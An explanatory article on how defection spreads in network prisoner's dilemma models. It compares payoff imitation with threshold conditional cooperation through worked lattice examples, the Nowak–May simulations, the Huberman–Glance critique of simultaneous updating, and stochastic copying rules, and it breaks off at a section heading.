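# How payoff imitation and conditional cooperation spread defection through a network

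## The game, the network and the two rules

An evolutionary game on a network models a population whose members repeatedly play a simple game with the same few contacts and occasionally change how they play. These players can represent people, animals or computer programs. Biologists, economists and physicists use such models mainly to study cooperation, which here means giving something up so that someone else gains. Defectors accept this benefit from others but give up nothing. They earn more than the cooperators they exploit, so defection can spread from player to player. How far it spreads depends heavily on the rule players use to revise their choices.

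The two main families of rule are payoff imitation and conditional cooperation. Under payoff imitation, a player copies a neighbour who earned more. Under conditional cooperation, a player cooperates only if enough neighbours cooperated in the last round, regardless of what anyone earned. Under either rule, a cooperator surrounded by defectors will probably start to defect, but the two rules can prescribe opposite moves for the same player in the same round.

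### The prisoner's dilemma and its two simplified forms

The game is nearly always the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns R (the reward); if both defect, each earns P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein give the classical values as T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*. They add the usual second condition, 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. With these values, a player earns more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), but two defectors earn only 1 each, while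 two cooperators earn 3 each.

Theorists usually reduce the game's four payoffs to a single adjustable one, T. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, a defector gets T from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. T normally lies between 1 and 2. Nowak (2006) uses this form in *Spatial Games*, with a vanishingly small payoff for mutual defection. The one-parameter game is a borderline case of the prisoner's dilemma, because a player facing a defector gets 0 whether they cooperate or defect. Cimini and Sánchez (2014) call it the "weak" version in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*.

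The shortcut of setting the payoff for mutual defection to 0 can change the results. In *Robustness and fragility*, a chapter of their textbook on simulated games, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) report simulations in which about 32% of players kept cooperating at T = 1.85. When they raised the payoff for mutual defection from 0 to 0.1, cooperation no longer took hold, and at best a few small clusters of cooperators survived even when nearly everyone cooperated at the start. At T = 1.3 cooperation held up under the same change, so the problem mainly affects results at high temptation.

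The other simplification is the giving game, usually called the donation game. A cooperator gives a neighbour a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b larger than c, and a defector gives nothing. In the notation of *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), two cooperators earn b − c each, two defectors earn 0, and in a mixed pair the defector earns b while the cooperator earns −c. Only the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c matters, since doubling both numbers just changes the units. Defecting saves exactly c against any partner in this game, whereas in the one-parameter game it gains T − 1 against a cooperator and nothing against another defector.

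### Neighbours, degree and clustering

A network is a set of players and the links between them. Two linked players are neighbours, and they play the game with each other every round. A player's degree, k, is their number of neighbours. On a square grid, or lattice, k is 4 if only the players above, below, left and right count as neighbours, and 8 if the diagonal ones count too. In other networks, k can vary between players, and a few players, called hubs, may have very many neighbours while most have few.

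Clustering describes whether a player's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. *Implementing network metrics*, another chapter of the same textbook, defines it for one player as the number of links among that player's neighbours divided by the number that could exist. On the four-neighbour grid it is zero, because a player's neighbours are never linked to one another. On the eight-neighbour grid 12 of the 28 possible links exist, which gives about 0.43. Networks with the same degree can differ widely in clustering. Among players of degree 10, clustering is about 0.1 if links fall at random and 0.67 if the players stand in a circle and each links to the five nearest on either side. When clustering is high, two neighbouring defectors often have other neighbours in common, which matters a lot if it takes more than one defector to turn a cooperator into a defector.

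In nearly all these models, a player makes one choice per round and applies it to every neighbour. A player can therefore retaliate against one defector only by defecting against everyone, including neighbours who cooperated. Those neighbours may then retaliate in turn, which is how conditional cooperation can spread defection beyond the original pair.

In a well-mixed population, players have no fixed neighbours and draw new partners each round. Defectors then always earn more on average than cooperators, so imitation leads to general defection. In 1992, however, Martin Nowak and Robert May found that cooperators on a grid could survive by forming clusters. Such results led to the claim, called network reciprocity, that a fixed network of contacts by itself sustains cooperation.

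### What each rule requires a player to know

The strictest form of payoff imitation is imitate-the-best, also called unconditional imitation. After each round, every player adds up the earnings from all their games and compares the total with their neighbours' totals. In the next round, the player copies the move of whoever earned most, or keeps their own move if they earned most themselves. Modellers settle ties differently. Cimini and Sánchez let a player switch only if a neighbour earned strictly more, while Izquierdo and colleagues pick at random among the top earners. Gentler versions of payoff imitation also compare total earnings, but a player copies a neighbour who earned more only with some probability.

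The simplest form of conditional cooperation is a threshold rule, under which a player defects if at least θ neighbours defected in the last round and otherwise cooperates. The switching threshold θ is a whole number. A player with θ = 1 defects if any neighbour did. With four neighbours and θ = 2, a player cooperates as long as three or more neighbours did. If θ is 0 the player always defects, and if θ exceeds the number of neighbours the player always cooperates. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012) grades players along a similar scale, from unconditional cooperators to unconditional defectors, in a game where groups share a common pot. There, however, a promising sign from others in the group is enough for conditional players to cooperate, whereas the threshold rule counts what neighbours actually did. Real people rarely switch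 at a sharp threshold. Many just become more likely to cooperate the more their neighbours do, and for some the response also depends on their own last move (moody conditional cooperation).

The difference between the rules is clearest for a single player. Suppose Ada is a cooperator on the four-neighbour grid in the one-parameter game, where a cooperator earns 1 for each cooperating neighbour and a defector earns T for each.

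Suppose first that everyone on the grid cooperates except the player on Ada's right. Ada earns 3. Her other three neighbours are not next to the defector, so they earn 4 each. The defector has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4T, which is more than 4 for any T above 1. Under imitate-the-best, this one defecting neighbour is enough to make Ada defect too.

Now suppose that cooperators fill the upper half of the grid and defectors the lower half, except for Ada, a lone cooperator in the first row below the border. The players to her left, to her right and below her all defect, so she earns only 1. The defectors on either side of her each have two cooperating neighbours, Ada and the player directly above them, and earn 2T. The defector below her has only Ada and earns T. The cooperator above her has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4, the highest payoff near Ada as long as T is below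 2. Ada copies that cooperator and keeps cooperating, even though three of her four neighbours defect.

| | One defecting neighbour | Three defecting neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's own earnings | 3 | 1 |
| Best-paid cooperating neighbour | 4 | 4 |
| Best-paid defecting neighbour | 4T (6 if T = 1.5) | 2T (3 if T = 1.5) |
| Ada's next move, imitate-the-best | defect | cooperate |
| Ada's next move, threshold θ = 2 | cooperate | defect |

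A threshold player makes the opposite choice in both cases, cooperating with one defecting neighbour and defecting with three. No value of θ can reproduce Ada's choices under imitation, because any θ that makes her defect with one defecting neighbour also makes her defect with three.

To apply the threshold rule, Ada needs to know only her four neighbours' last moves. To apply imitate-the-best, she needs their earnings, which depend on their own neighbours, most of whom she has never played. On this grid, her next move under imitation is determined by the moves of 13 players (Ada, her four neighbours and the eight players two steps away). Nowak counts 25 on the eight-neighbour grid. So θ is a fixed property of the player under the threshold rule, while under imitation the number of defectors needed to turn a cooperator varies with the surroundings and with T.

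Imitation acts like a constant-threshold rule only at very harsh payoffs. Schweitzer and colleagues show that defection takes over the whole four-neighbour grid when a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns more than a cooperator with four (T + 3P > 4R). Every defector next to a cooperator then earns more than every cooperator, so a single defecting neighbour is always enough to convert a cooperator, as if θ were 1. In the one-parameter game, this would require T to exceed 4, far outside the usual range.

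On networks where players have different numbers of neighbours, the model must also specify whether they compare total earnings or average earnings per game. A hub's total can be higher simply because it plays more games, an advantage that averaging removes, as in the model of Wang and colleagues. The number of neighbours also affects the threshold rule, since θ = 2 is half the neighbourhood of a player with four neighbours but a tenth of it for a hub with twenty.

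Real players may not have the information that payoff imitation requires. Cimini and Sánchez point out that people often see what others do without knowing how much they gain by it. The two researchers simulated seven revision rules on six kinds of population, some with fixed networks and one well-mixed. Under the four rules that use neighbours' earnings, the network could change how much cooperation survived. It brought no advantage under the other three, which were copying a random neighbour regardless of success, choosing whatever would have earned the most against the neighbours' last moves, and learning from one's own past earnings. Conditional cooperation also ignores neighbours' earnings, but it was not among the seven rules, so the result applies to it only by extension.

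### Order of moves, seeds and cascades

A model must also specify when players revise their choices. Under synchronous updating, all players revise at the same time, based on the same past round. Under one-at-a-time updating, a single player revises while the others keep their current choices, then another does. Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes synchronous updating as suitable for organisms with distinct generations or seasonal rhythms, and one-at-a-time updating as more apt for many social systems, where people change their minds independently.

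Whether players update together or one at a time can reverse a result. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance put one defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators who imitated the nearby player with the highest payoff. When all players updated together, cooperators and defectors still coexisted in an elaborate symmetrical pattern after 217 generations. When they updated one at a time, every player was defecting within about 100 generations. Izquierdo and colleagues found the same at T = 1.85, where the share of cooperators fell from 32% to zero, and they cite earlier work in which having about 15% of players out of step was enough to produce the effect. The effect also depends on temptation. At T = 1.3, more than half the players still cooperated in the long run when they updated one at a time.

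To trace how defection spreads, researchers often plant a seed, a player fixed as a permanent defector or a permanent cooperator. Suppose the seed is a defector and everyone else follows the threshold rule with θ = 1. The seed's neighbours defect and keep defecting, their neighbours follow a round later, and the switching continues until it reaches everyone with a path to the seed. Such a chain, in which each new defector helps to make the next cooperator defect, is a cascade. With a higher θ, it may stop after a few steps or never start. Fixing the seed matters because, with θ = 1, a player who follows the rule but defects just once sees four cooperating neighbours and returns to cooperation in the same round that the neighbours switch to defection.

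For any model or experiment of this kind, we can ask how many defecting neighbours it takes to turn a cooperator, how far defection spreads from where it began, and how much cooperation is left at the end. Answering the first question is not enough to answer the second, because the arrangement of players matters as well as their number. *Analysis of these models*, also from the textbook by Izquierdo and colleagues, describes three runs of imitate-the-best at T = 1.15, each starting with four cooperators on an 80-by-80 grid of defectors. Four cooperators in a square spread until everyone cooperated. Four in an L-shape became a small cluster that travelled across the grid indefinitely, and four in a line vanished in one round.

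The last question depends on when a run counts as finished. In one run on an 81-by-81 grid, starting from a single defector at T = 1.85, the pattern kept changing for about 1.5 million rounds before it settled into full defection. No experiment with people lasts nearly that long. The final level of cooperation therefore means the share of players cooperating once that share has stopped drifting, or the average around which it fluctuates, even if individual players are still switching.

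## One defector among players who copy the best-paid neighbour

Defection is easy to follow from player to player in the grid model that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992, because nothing in it is random after the starting arrangement is set. Players fill a large square grid. Each plays the one-parameter game with its eight neighbours and with itself, and adds up the nine payoffs. Then all players apply imitate-the-best simultaneously. They remember nothing from earlier rounds.

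In *Necessity and Chance*, a published lecture, May argues that playing against oneself is reasonable if each site holds an organised group rather than one individual. Self-play gives a cooperator one extra point and a defector nothing, so it slightly favours cooperation.

Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, recall that Robert Axelrod had already used the copying rule in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He put players on a four-neighbour grid and let them switch to the strategy of their highest-scoring neighbour. They met the same partners repeatedly and could retaliate. When he put a single permanent defector among players who repeated each partner's last move, defection spread in a snowflake pattern that left islands of cooperators. Nowak and May later removed retaliation and found that cooperators could still survive.

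### The lone defector and its eight converts

In a grid of cooperators, each player earns 9, one point from each of its eight neighbours and one from itself. If one player becomes a defector, it earns 8T, and its neighbours' earnings fall to 8 because each has lost one cooperating partner.

The defector therefore earns more than any of its eight neighbours as soon as T exceeds 1. But each neighbour also borders cooperators further out that are not next to the defector and still earn 9. Under imitate-the-best, the neighbours switch only if the defector earns more than those cooperators too, which requires 8T > 9, or T > 1.125. All eight neighbours then defect in the next round, and the lone defector becomes a 3×3 block of defectors.

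Each defector in the block now earns much less than the first defector did. The one in the centre has only defecting neighbours and earns 0. The four in the middle of the sides have three cooperating neighbours each and earn 3T, and the four at the corners have five and earn 5T. The cooperators just outside the block earn 6, 7 or 8 if they touch three, two or one of the defectors, respectively, and those one step further out earn 9.

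Whether the block grows, shrinks or stays the same size depends on 5T. Every cooperator touching the block also touches a player who earns 9, so the block can expand only if 5T is greater than 9, which means T must be above 1.8. A corner defector can see a cooperator earning 8, so it switches back to cooperation if 5T is less than 8. A defector in the middle of a side can see a cooperator earning 7, so it switches back if 5T is less than 7. The centre player sees only defectors, so it always keeps defecting.

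| Temptation T | What becomes of one defector |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.125 | It keeps defecting and turns nobody |
| 1.125 to 1.4 | It turns eight neighbours, all eight switch back a round later, and the cycle repeats |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | It turns eight neighbours, the corners switch back first and leave a cross of five, then the arms of the cross switch back, and the cycle repeats |
| 1.6 to 1.8 | The 3×3 block stays as it is for good |
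| Above 1.8 | The block grows to 5×5 and continues to spread |

Below T = 1.8, defection that starts from a single player never spreads beyond the eight players next to it. Szabó and Fáth cite this as a case where copying successful neighbours itself stops exploitation from spreading. Each neighbour who starts to defect lowers the original defector's payoff by leaving it one fewer cooperator to exploit.

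Nowak works through the same invasion without self-play. Each cooperator then earns one point less, so every threshold drops, but the order of events stays the same. A lone defector turns its neighbours into defectors at any T above 1, the cross of five appears from 1.2, the block becomes stable at 1.4, and it starts to grow at 1.6.

### A straight front

Suppose defectors fill one half of the grid and cooperators the other, with a long straight border between them. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, so it earns 6, including the point from self-play. The cooperator behind it earns 9. A defector on the border has only three cooperating neighbours, so it earns 3T, and the defectors further back earn 0.

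A cooperator in the front row compares the 9 earned by the player behind it with the 3T earned by the players opposite, so it keeps cooperating until T reaches 3, well beyond the range that people normally study. A defector in the front row compares the 6 earned by the cooperators opposite with the 3T that it and the defectors beside it earn, and it switches to cooperation if T is below 2. The cooperators' front therefore advances one row per round when T is below 2 and stands still when T is between 2 and 3.

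Whether a cooperator switches depends on how much its best-paid defecting neighbour earns, and that depends on how many cooperators the defector has around it. A defector with n cooperating neighbours earns nT, which beats an undisturbed cooperator when T is greater than 9/n. A lone defector has eight cooperating neighbours, so it can convert a cooperator once T exceeds 1.125. A defector at the corner of a block has five. On a straight front each defector has only three, so even three of them side by side cannot convert a cooperator until T exceeds 3.

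Both cases can occur in the same round around the same block, for example a 5×5 block of defectors with T = 1.9. The cooperator diagonally beyond a corner has only one defecting neighbour, but it defects because that neighbour earns 9.5. The cooperator opposite the middle of a side has three defecting neighbours, who earn 5.7 each. It continues to cooperate, and the defector facing it switches to cooperation. As with Ada on the four-neighbour grid, no fixed switching threshold could produce both cooperators' responses.

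### Temptation between 1.8 and 2

Between these two values, defectors win at corners and cooperators win along straight edges. A single cooperator in a grid of defectors earns only its own point and disappears in one round. In a 2×2 block, each cooperator earns 4, while the best-paid defectors around the block touch two of its members and earn 2T. If T is below 2, the surrounding defectors copy the cooperators and the block grows to 4×4.

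Cooperators and defectors can each invade the other, but neither eliminates the other. May describes clusters of both kinds that endlessly expand, collide and break up, while the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318. On a 400-by-400 grid that began with 60% cooperators scattered at random, the share fluctuated near that figure within 300 rounds. A grid of cooperators with one defector in the middle approached the same level, although its pattern was perfectly symmetrical.

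May derives the number from the symmetrical case. After t rounds, where t is a power of two, the outline of the defectors' territory is a square 2t + 1 players wide. Over the next t rounds, its corners move outwards while cooperators retake ground along its four sides, and then the outline becomes a square again, about twice as wide. After i rounds of this cycle, the enclosing square is 2t + 1 + 2i players wide, and May counts roughly 4 × 2i × (2t + 1 − 2i) cooperators inside it. They stand in four notches, one on each side, each about 2i players deep because the cooperators have retaken i rows and the advancing corners have enclosed another i.

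When t is large and s stands for i/t, the cooperators' share of the square comes to 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)². Its average as s runs from 0 to 1 is

4 ∫₀¹ s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² ds = 12 ln 2 − 8 ≈ 0.318.

May calls this a crude approximation because it leaves out any cooperators elsewhere in the square. It fits the symmetrical patterns better than he and Nowak expected, and he writes that they do not know why it also fits the irregular ones. The agreement is therefore an observation from simulations, and the formula does not prove that 0.318 has to appear from other starting arrangements.

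*Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* (2017) simulates a game of the same kind and shows that the boundaries of these clusters are so convoluted that they seem to fill the plane as the grid gets larger (the fractal dimension of the boundary is consistent with 2).

Outside the range from 1.8 to 2, the final level of cooperation depends on the players' starting arrangement. Only clusters of cooperators can keep growing below that range, and only clusters of defectors can above it. Nowak's pictures, made without self-play, show cooperation giving way to defection as T rises. At T = 1.10 a mostly cooperative grid contains thin lines of defectors and a few isolated ones that blink on and off. At 1.55 the defectors form an irregular but motionless network, and most players still cooperate. At 1.70, on a grid that began with equal numbers of both, defectors hold nearly every site and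 cooperators survive in a few frozen clusters.

The starting share of cooperators matters most when it is low. Szabó and Fáth ran ten simulations for each starting share on a grid of a million players, and the results varied much more between runs when few players cooperated at the start. Cooperators last only if some of them happen to form a compact group, and such groups are rare when a few cooperators are scattered at random. But with self-play, a rectangle of cooperators at least three players wide in each direction survives at any T between 2 and 3, though it cannot grow.

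### How narrow the range is

The cooperation level of 0.318 depends on details that would mean little in any real population. Without self-play, the range in which both sides can invade shrinks from 1.8–2 to 1.6–1.667, a third of its former width, and cooperation settles at about 0.30. Nowak finds a similar shifting balance with four neighbours, between 1.33 and 1.5. On a hexagonal grid, where each player has six neighbours, he finds that cooperators and defectors coexist in more static patterns, without the shifting balance. When he scatters the players irregularly over the plane, the patterns are also more static, and the final level of cooperation depends on the starting conditions.

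Cooperators and defectors can also coexist without a grid. In *Prisoner's Dilemma in One-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, Pereira, Martinez and Espíndola (2007) lined up 1,000 players in a row, each playing the four nearest on either side. Cooperators and defectors coexisted at temptation payoffs between 1.8 and 2 with self-play, and between 1.6 and 1.667 without it, the same ranges as on the eight-neighbour grid. Cooperators also did better with self-play.

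The payoff for mutual defection, P, matters more. May states that no finding changes qualitatively if P is positive but well below 1. On a straight front, how far below 1 it must be depends on T. A front-row defector earns T from each of its three cooperating neighbours and P from each of its five defecting neighbours and from itself, 3T + 6P in total. The cooperators opposite still earn 6, so they advance only if T + 2P is less than 2. At P = 0.1, T must be below 1.8.

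That explains why, in the simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues, the same small change to P ended stable cooperation at T = 1.85 but did little harm to it at T = 1.3. A corner defector also gains from P. It earns 5T + 4P, so at P = 0.1 defectors can grow at corners from T = 1.72. The range of T in which both sides invade is now lower and narrower, from 1.72 to 1.8. By the same arithmetic, it closes once P reaches one sixth.

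When players don't play against themselves, a front of cooperators advances if 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P, according to Nowak and Sigmund. With R = 1 and S = 0, no T above 1 meets this condition if P is 0.4 or more. Alonso, Fernández and Fort, in *Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata revisited*, ran the model at P = 0.5 with four neighbours and with eight, and no cooperators survived in either case. Nowak and May's cooperators thus depend on defectors getting almost nothing from one another. With the classical prisoner's dilemma payoffs, mutual defection gives each player a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

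### The dispute over simultaneous updating

In 1993 Huberman and Glance criticized the model on different grounds. They argued that in most social settings people don't all revise their choices at the same moment, but act at different times, on information that may be imperfect or out of date. They therefore updated the model one player at a time. General defection followed quickly from any start that contained at least one defector, and they concluded that the results on territory and cooperation, and the seemingly universal 0.318, were in doubt.

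The straight front shows why the order of moves matters so much. When everyone revises together, a row of defectors becomes a row of cooperators, and the front stays straight. Suppose instead that T is 1.9 and one defector in the middle of the front revises alone. It sees cooperators earning 6 and defectors earning 5.7, so it starts to cooperate. The defectors on either side of it now have a fourth cooperating neighbour each and earn 7.6, while the best-paid cooperator next to them earns 7, so they keep defecting. When the first player revises again, it copies them and returns to defection.

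A defector, by contrast, can advance alone. A player who starts to defect just beyond the corner of a block has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 13.3. Updating players one at a time therefore holds back cooperators, who need to advance together, but does little harm to defectors. Nowak makes the general point that random timing disturbs straight lines, and irregular boundaries favour defectors.

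The lone cooperator has this problem only when 4T > 7, or T > 1.75. At lower values of T, its neighbours follow and the front advances, though less tidily. This fits what Izquierdo and colleagues found, that cooperation at T = 1.3 survives one-at-a-time updating.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May answered in 1994 with a less orderly model. They scattered the players at random and let them revise one at a time. Instead of always copying the highest scorer, players copied a neighbour with a probability that rose with its score. Nowak and Sigmund describe this probability as proportional to the neighbour's score raised to the power m. At m = 0 scores have no effect, at m = 1 the probability is proportional to the score, and as m grows without limit the rule becomes imitate-the-best again. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May mapped the outcome for every m and for T between 1 and 2, both with all players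 revising together and with players revising one at a time.

Cooperators persisted in substantial but different parts of the two maps. Nowak and Sigmund concede that, as Huberman and Glance had shown, coexistence at high temptation needs simultaneous updating when players strictly copy their best-paid neighbour. At m = 1, however, cooperators survive at more values of T when players revise one at a time, though the region is small in either case.

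In his own reply, May called it an extreme view that continuous interaction is always the realistic case in biology, but granted that the symmetrical patterns have no direct biological significance. He maintained that cooperators and defectors can persist together over a broad range of T values.

On this evidence, both sides are right about different parts of the model. The cooperator fraction of 0.318 depends on all players updating at once, as Huberman and Glance showed, so it is not a general constant of cooperation. Cooperators can survive at low temptation without simultaneous updating. Nowak shows them spreading from a 3×3 block into a grid of defectors when players update one at a time, without self-play, even at the fairly high temptation of T = 1.59. They can do this because they also advance from the ends of a front, where defectors have fewer cooperators to exploit.

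Huberman and Glance also reported a result that qualifies their own conclusion. They let players revise one at a time but using old scores, as people would if news reached them slowly. The longer the delay, the more cooperation there was in the end. They did not explain why.

The timing of moves may matter less for other forms of payoff imitation. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, report that in their earlier work on grids, only imitate-the-best gave results that depended on timing. They also found that this rule can protect cooperators even when players don't follow it perfectly. In their simulations, each player usually copied the best-paid neighbour, but occasionally picked a neighbour at random and, if that neighbour had earned more, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

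They tried this in a harsher game, in which a cooperator loses 0.7 to each defector and T is 1.1. On 10,000 players without self-play, strict imitate-the-best ended in full defection, because a front-row cooperator earned 2.9 and the defectors facing it earned 3.3, so the cooperators could not advance. The occasional random copying alone also ended in full defection. Over a wide range of mixtures of the two rules, nearly everyone cooperated, whether players updated their strategies together or in turn. Random copying dented the straight fronts, nearby defectors then had a better-paid cooperator to copy, and the rest of the row followed.

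Dents in a front thus seem to help cooperators here, but defectors in Nowak's account. Roca and colleagues find that the effect reverses at T = 4/3. An uneven front helps cooperators below that value, but above it leaves some defector with enough cooperating neighbours to start an invasion.

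## Copying by chance in proportion to payoff

Under imitate-the-best, a player always copies the top earner nearby, however narrow the lead. Under most other forms of payoff imitation, a player is more likely to copy a neighbour who earned more, but it may also keep its own move or, under some rules, copy a neighbour who earned less. In the prisoner's dilemma, this element of chance removes most of the cooperation that a grid can sustain. The cooperation that survives depends partly on whether players weigh their own earnings when they decide whom to copy.

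### Three rules and their odds

Under proportional imitation, a player i picks one neighbour j at random and compares their earnings, written π. If j earned more, i copies j's move with probability

(πⱼ − πᵢ) / Φ,

and otherwise i keeps its own move. Φ is the largest gap in earnings that the game allows between the two, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the one-parameter game it equals T times the larger of their degrees. Take Ada, the cooperator on the four-neighbour grid, at T = 1.5. If she earns 3 and picks a defector who earns 6, she copies it with probability (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5.

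The Fermi rule, which takes its formula from physics, also starts with one random neighbour. The player copies that neighbour with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(πᵢ − πⱼ)/K]),

where K is the noise. With K = 1, Ada copies the same defector with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95, and with K = 10 the figure is 0.57. When K is close to zero, players copy nearly every neighbour who earned more and almost none who earned less. When K is very large, they copy about half the time whatever anyone earned. Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009), in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, suggest two readings of K: random fluctuation in the payoffs themselves, or the freedom of players to turn down a better move and even adopt a worse one. Many authors write β for 1/K.

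The death–birth rule comes from biology. A random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their offspring, each with a chance proportional to its fitness F:

Fⱼ / (sum of F over all the neighbours).

Interpreted as learning, the rule means that a player forgets its own move and copies one of its neighbours, chosen with probability proportional to fitness. Ada's defecting neighbour earns 6 and her three cooperating neighbours earn 4 each, so if fitness equals earnings, she defects with probability 6/(6 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 1/3. The fitness of the player who updates "is completely ignored" (*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, 2024), so Ada's own earnings do not affect this probability.

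The table gives Ada's chance of defecting in the next round in the two situations from the first section, again at T = 1.5.

| Rule | One defecting neighbour | Three defecting neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional imitation | 12.5% | 19% |
| Fermi rule, K = 1 | 24% | 60% |
| Fermi rule, K = 10 | 14% | 40% |
| Death–birth, fitness equal to earnings | 33% | 65% |
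| Death–birth, fitness 0.99 + 0.01 × earnings | 25% | 75% |

Under every rule that involves chance, Ada is more likely to defect with three defecting neighbours than with one, the reverse of what happens under imitate-the-best. But no threshold number of defectors makes her switch, and the number alone does not determine her chance of switching. If her single defecting neighbour had no cooperator to exploit except her, it would earn 1.5 against her 3, and under proportional imitation her chance of copying it would drop from 12.5% to zero. Her chance of having defected also grows over time. At 12.5% per round, it would reach nearly 50% within five rounds if nothing around her changed.

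In the last row, earnings have very little influence, so Ada's chance of defecting is almost exactly the share of her neighbours who defect. Theorists call this limit weak selection.

### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

Weak selection makes it possible to solve some models that could otherwise only be simulated. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) uses it to study the giving game with benefit b and cost c. A player's fitness is 1 − w + w × earnings, with w very small, on the grounds that many things besides this game affect how well an individual does.

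They placed one cooperator at random among N − 1 defectors and applied the death–birth rule until everyone made the same move. If earnings had no influence, each player's move would have the same chance of taking over, 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the lone cooperator's chance is higher than that. Where every player has k neighbours and the population is much larger than k, the condition is

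b/c > k.

A lone defector among cooperators then has less than a 1/N chance of taking over the network. The condition for this is demanding. With eight neighbours, each neighbour must gain more than eight times what the helper gives up for them. If we rescale payoffs so that mutual cooperation yields 1, the temptation must be below 8/7, or about 1.14, and a cooperator who meets a defector must lose less than 1/7.

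A ring of players, each with two neighbours, shows where the condition comes from. Suppose a long block of cooperators borders a long block of defectors. The cooperator at the border has one cooperating neighbour and earns b − 2c. The defector at the border also has one cooperating neighbour and earns b. One step back from the border, a cooperator earns 2b − 2c and a defector earns 0.

When the first defector gives up its move, its neighbours are the last cooperator, with payoff b − 2c, and a defector, with payoff 0. When the last cooperator gives up its move, its neighbours are a cooperator with payoff 2b − 2c and the first defector, with payoff b. In both cases the cooperating neighbour's payoff exceeds the defecting neighbour's by b − 2c, so cooperation tends to spread when b/c is above 2, the number of neighbours.

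On other networks the border is less regular, but the same calculation holds on average. A cooperator and a defector next to the same empty place each have k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them. It therefore receives b more but gives up ck, so its payoff exceeds the defector's by b − ck.

Copying produces the one extra cooperating neighbour. A defector can become a cooperator only by copying a cooperating neighbour, so a new cooperator always has at least one. A cooperator that becomes a defector has copied a defector, so at most k − 1 of its neighbours cooperate. Under weak selection the two kinds of switch are almost equally common. Links between cooperators therefore appear as fast as they vanish only if a cooperator has one more cooperator among k − 1 neighbours than a defector has.

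Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule with a million simulated runs for each setting, on rings, lattices, random networks and networks with hubs, with average degrees from 2 to 10. Meeting the rule was necessary on every network but not always sufficient. The simulated thresholds were furthest above the rule at degree 10 on networks where players differ in their number of neighbours, and the gap shrank as the population grew from 100 to 500. Wang and colleagues give an exact threshold for the benefit-to-cost ratio when all N players have k neighbours, k(N − 2)/(N − 2k). For k = 10 it is 12.25 among 100 players and about 10.4 among 500. In a population no larger than 2k, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough.

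The result is about the probability that cooperation takes over, not its final level, because every run ends with all players cooperating or all defecting. Among 500 players, a lone cooperator's strategy would take over 0.2% of the time if payoffs had no effect. Because w is tiny, the chance is only slightly higher when b/c > k, so a lone cooperator still nearly always disappears. Other researchers have since tested b/c > k on people, and a later section covers their results.

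### Why a player's own earnings matter

Suppose that players on the ring use the Fermi rule, so that each compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour. A player can change its move only by copying a neighbour whose move differs. The only such pair at the border is the last cooperator, who earns b − 2c, and the first defector, who earns b. The defector earns 2c more, however large b is.

The same holds on average for any k. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has among its own, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefit, while only the cooperator gives up payoff to help others. Ohtsuki and colleagues use this argument for birth–death copying, in which a successful player replaces a random neighbour, and it applies equally when two neighbours compare payoffs. Under either rule, a lone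 cooperator's chance of taking over is always below 1/N.

Wang and colleagues put both kinds of copying into one model. A player sees the earnings of s randomly chosen neighbours and gives its own earnings some weight. With zero weight on its own earnings and s equal to k, the model is the death–birth rule. With one neighbour and equal weights, it is the Fermi rule. In a large population where the player's own earnings count the same as each neighbour's, the threshold for b/c works out as

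[k(s + 1) − 2] / (s − 1).

| Neighbours seen (of 8) | Threshold, own earnings count equally | Threshold, own earnings ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no ratio is enough | earnings have no effect |
| 2 | 22 | 8 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 |

When players ignore their own earnings, seeing two neighbours is enough to give the death–birth result, and seeing more makes no difference. When players count their own earnings, each additional neighbour they see helps cooperation, but seeing all k of them lowers the threshold only to k + 2. Ohtsuki and colleagues had already found this threshold for players who choose among themselves and all their neighbours.

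Wang and colleagues trace the difference to whom a cooperator competes with. When a player decides whether to keep its own move or copy a neighbour's, the rivals are one step apart. A cooperator does badly in such contests because its cooperation raises its neighbours' payoffs. When a player chooses between two neighbours' moves, the rivals are two steps apart, and a cooperator can win if b is large enough. Giving weight to one's own earnings adds one-step contests. If players rely almost entirely on their own earnings, the network no longer benefits cooperators, and they fare as they would in a well-mixed population.

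They also find an exception in games where groups of players share a common pot: using more neighbours' earnings and less of one's own can hurt cooperation if the network has little clustering. By their formula, this can happen only if the population size N is smaller than (k² + k + 2)/2, which is 37 players when k is 8. In large populations, the usual pattern holds for group games too.

### How much of the lattice's benefit remains

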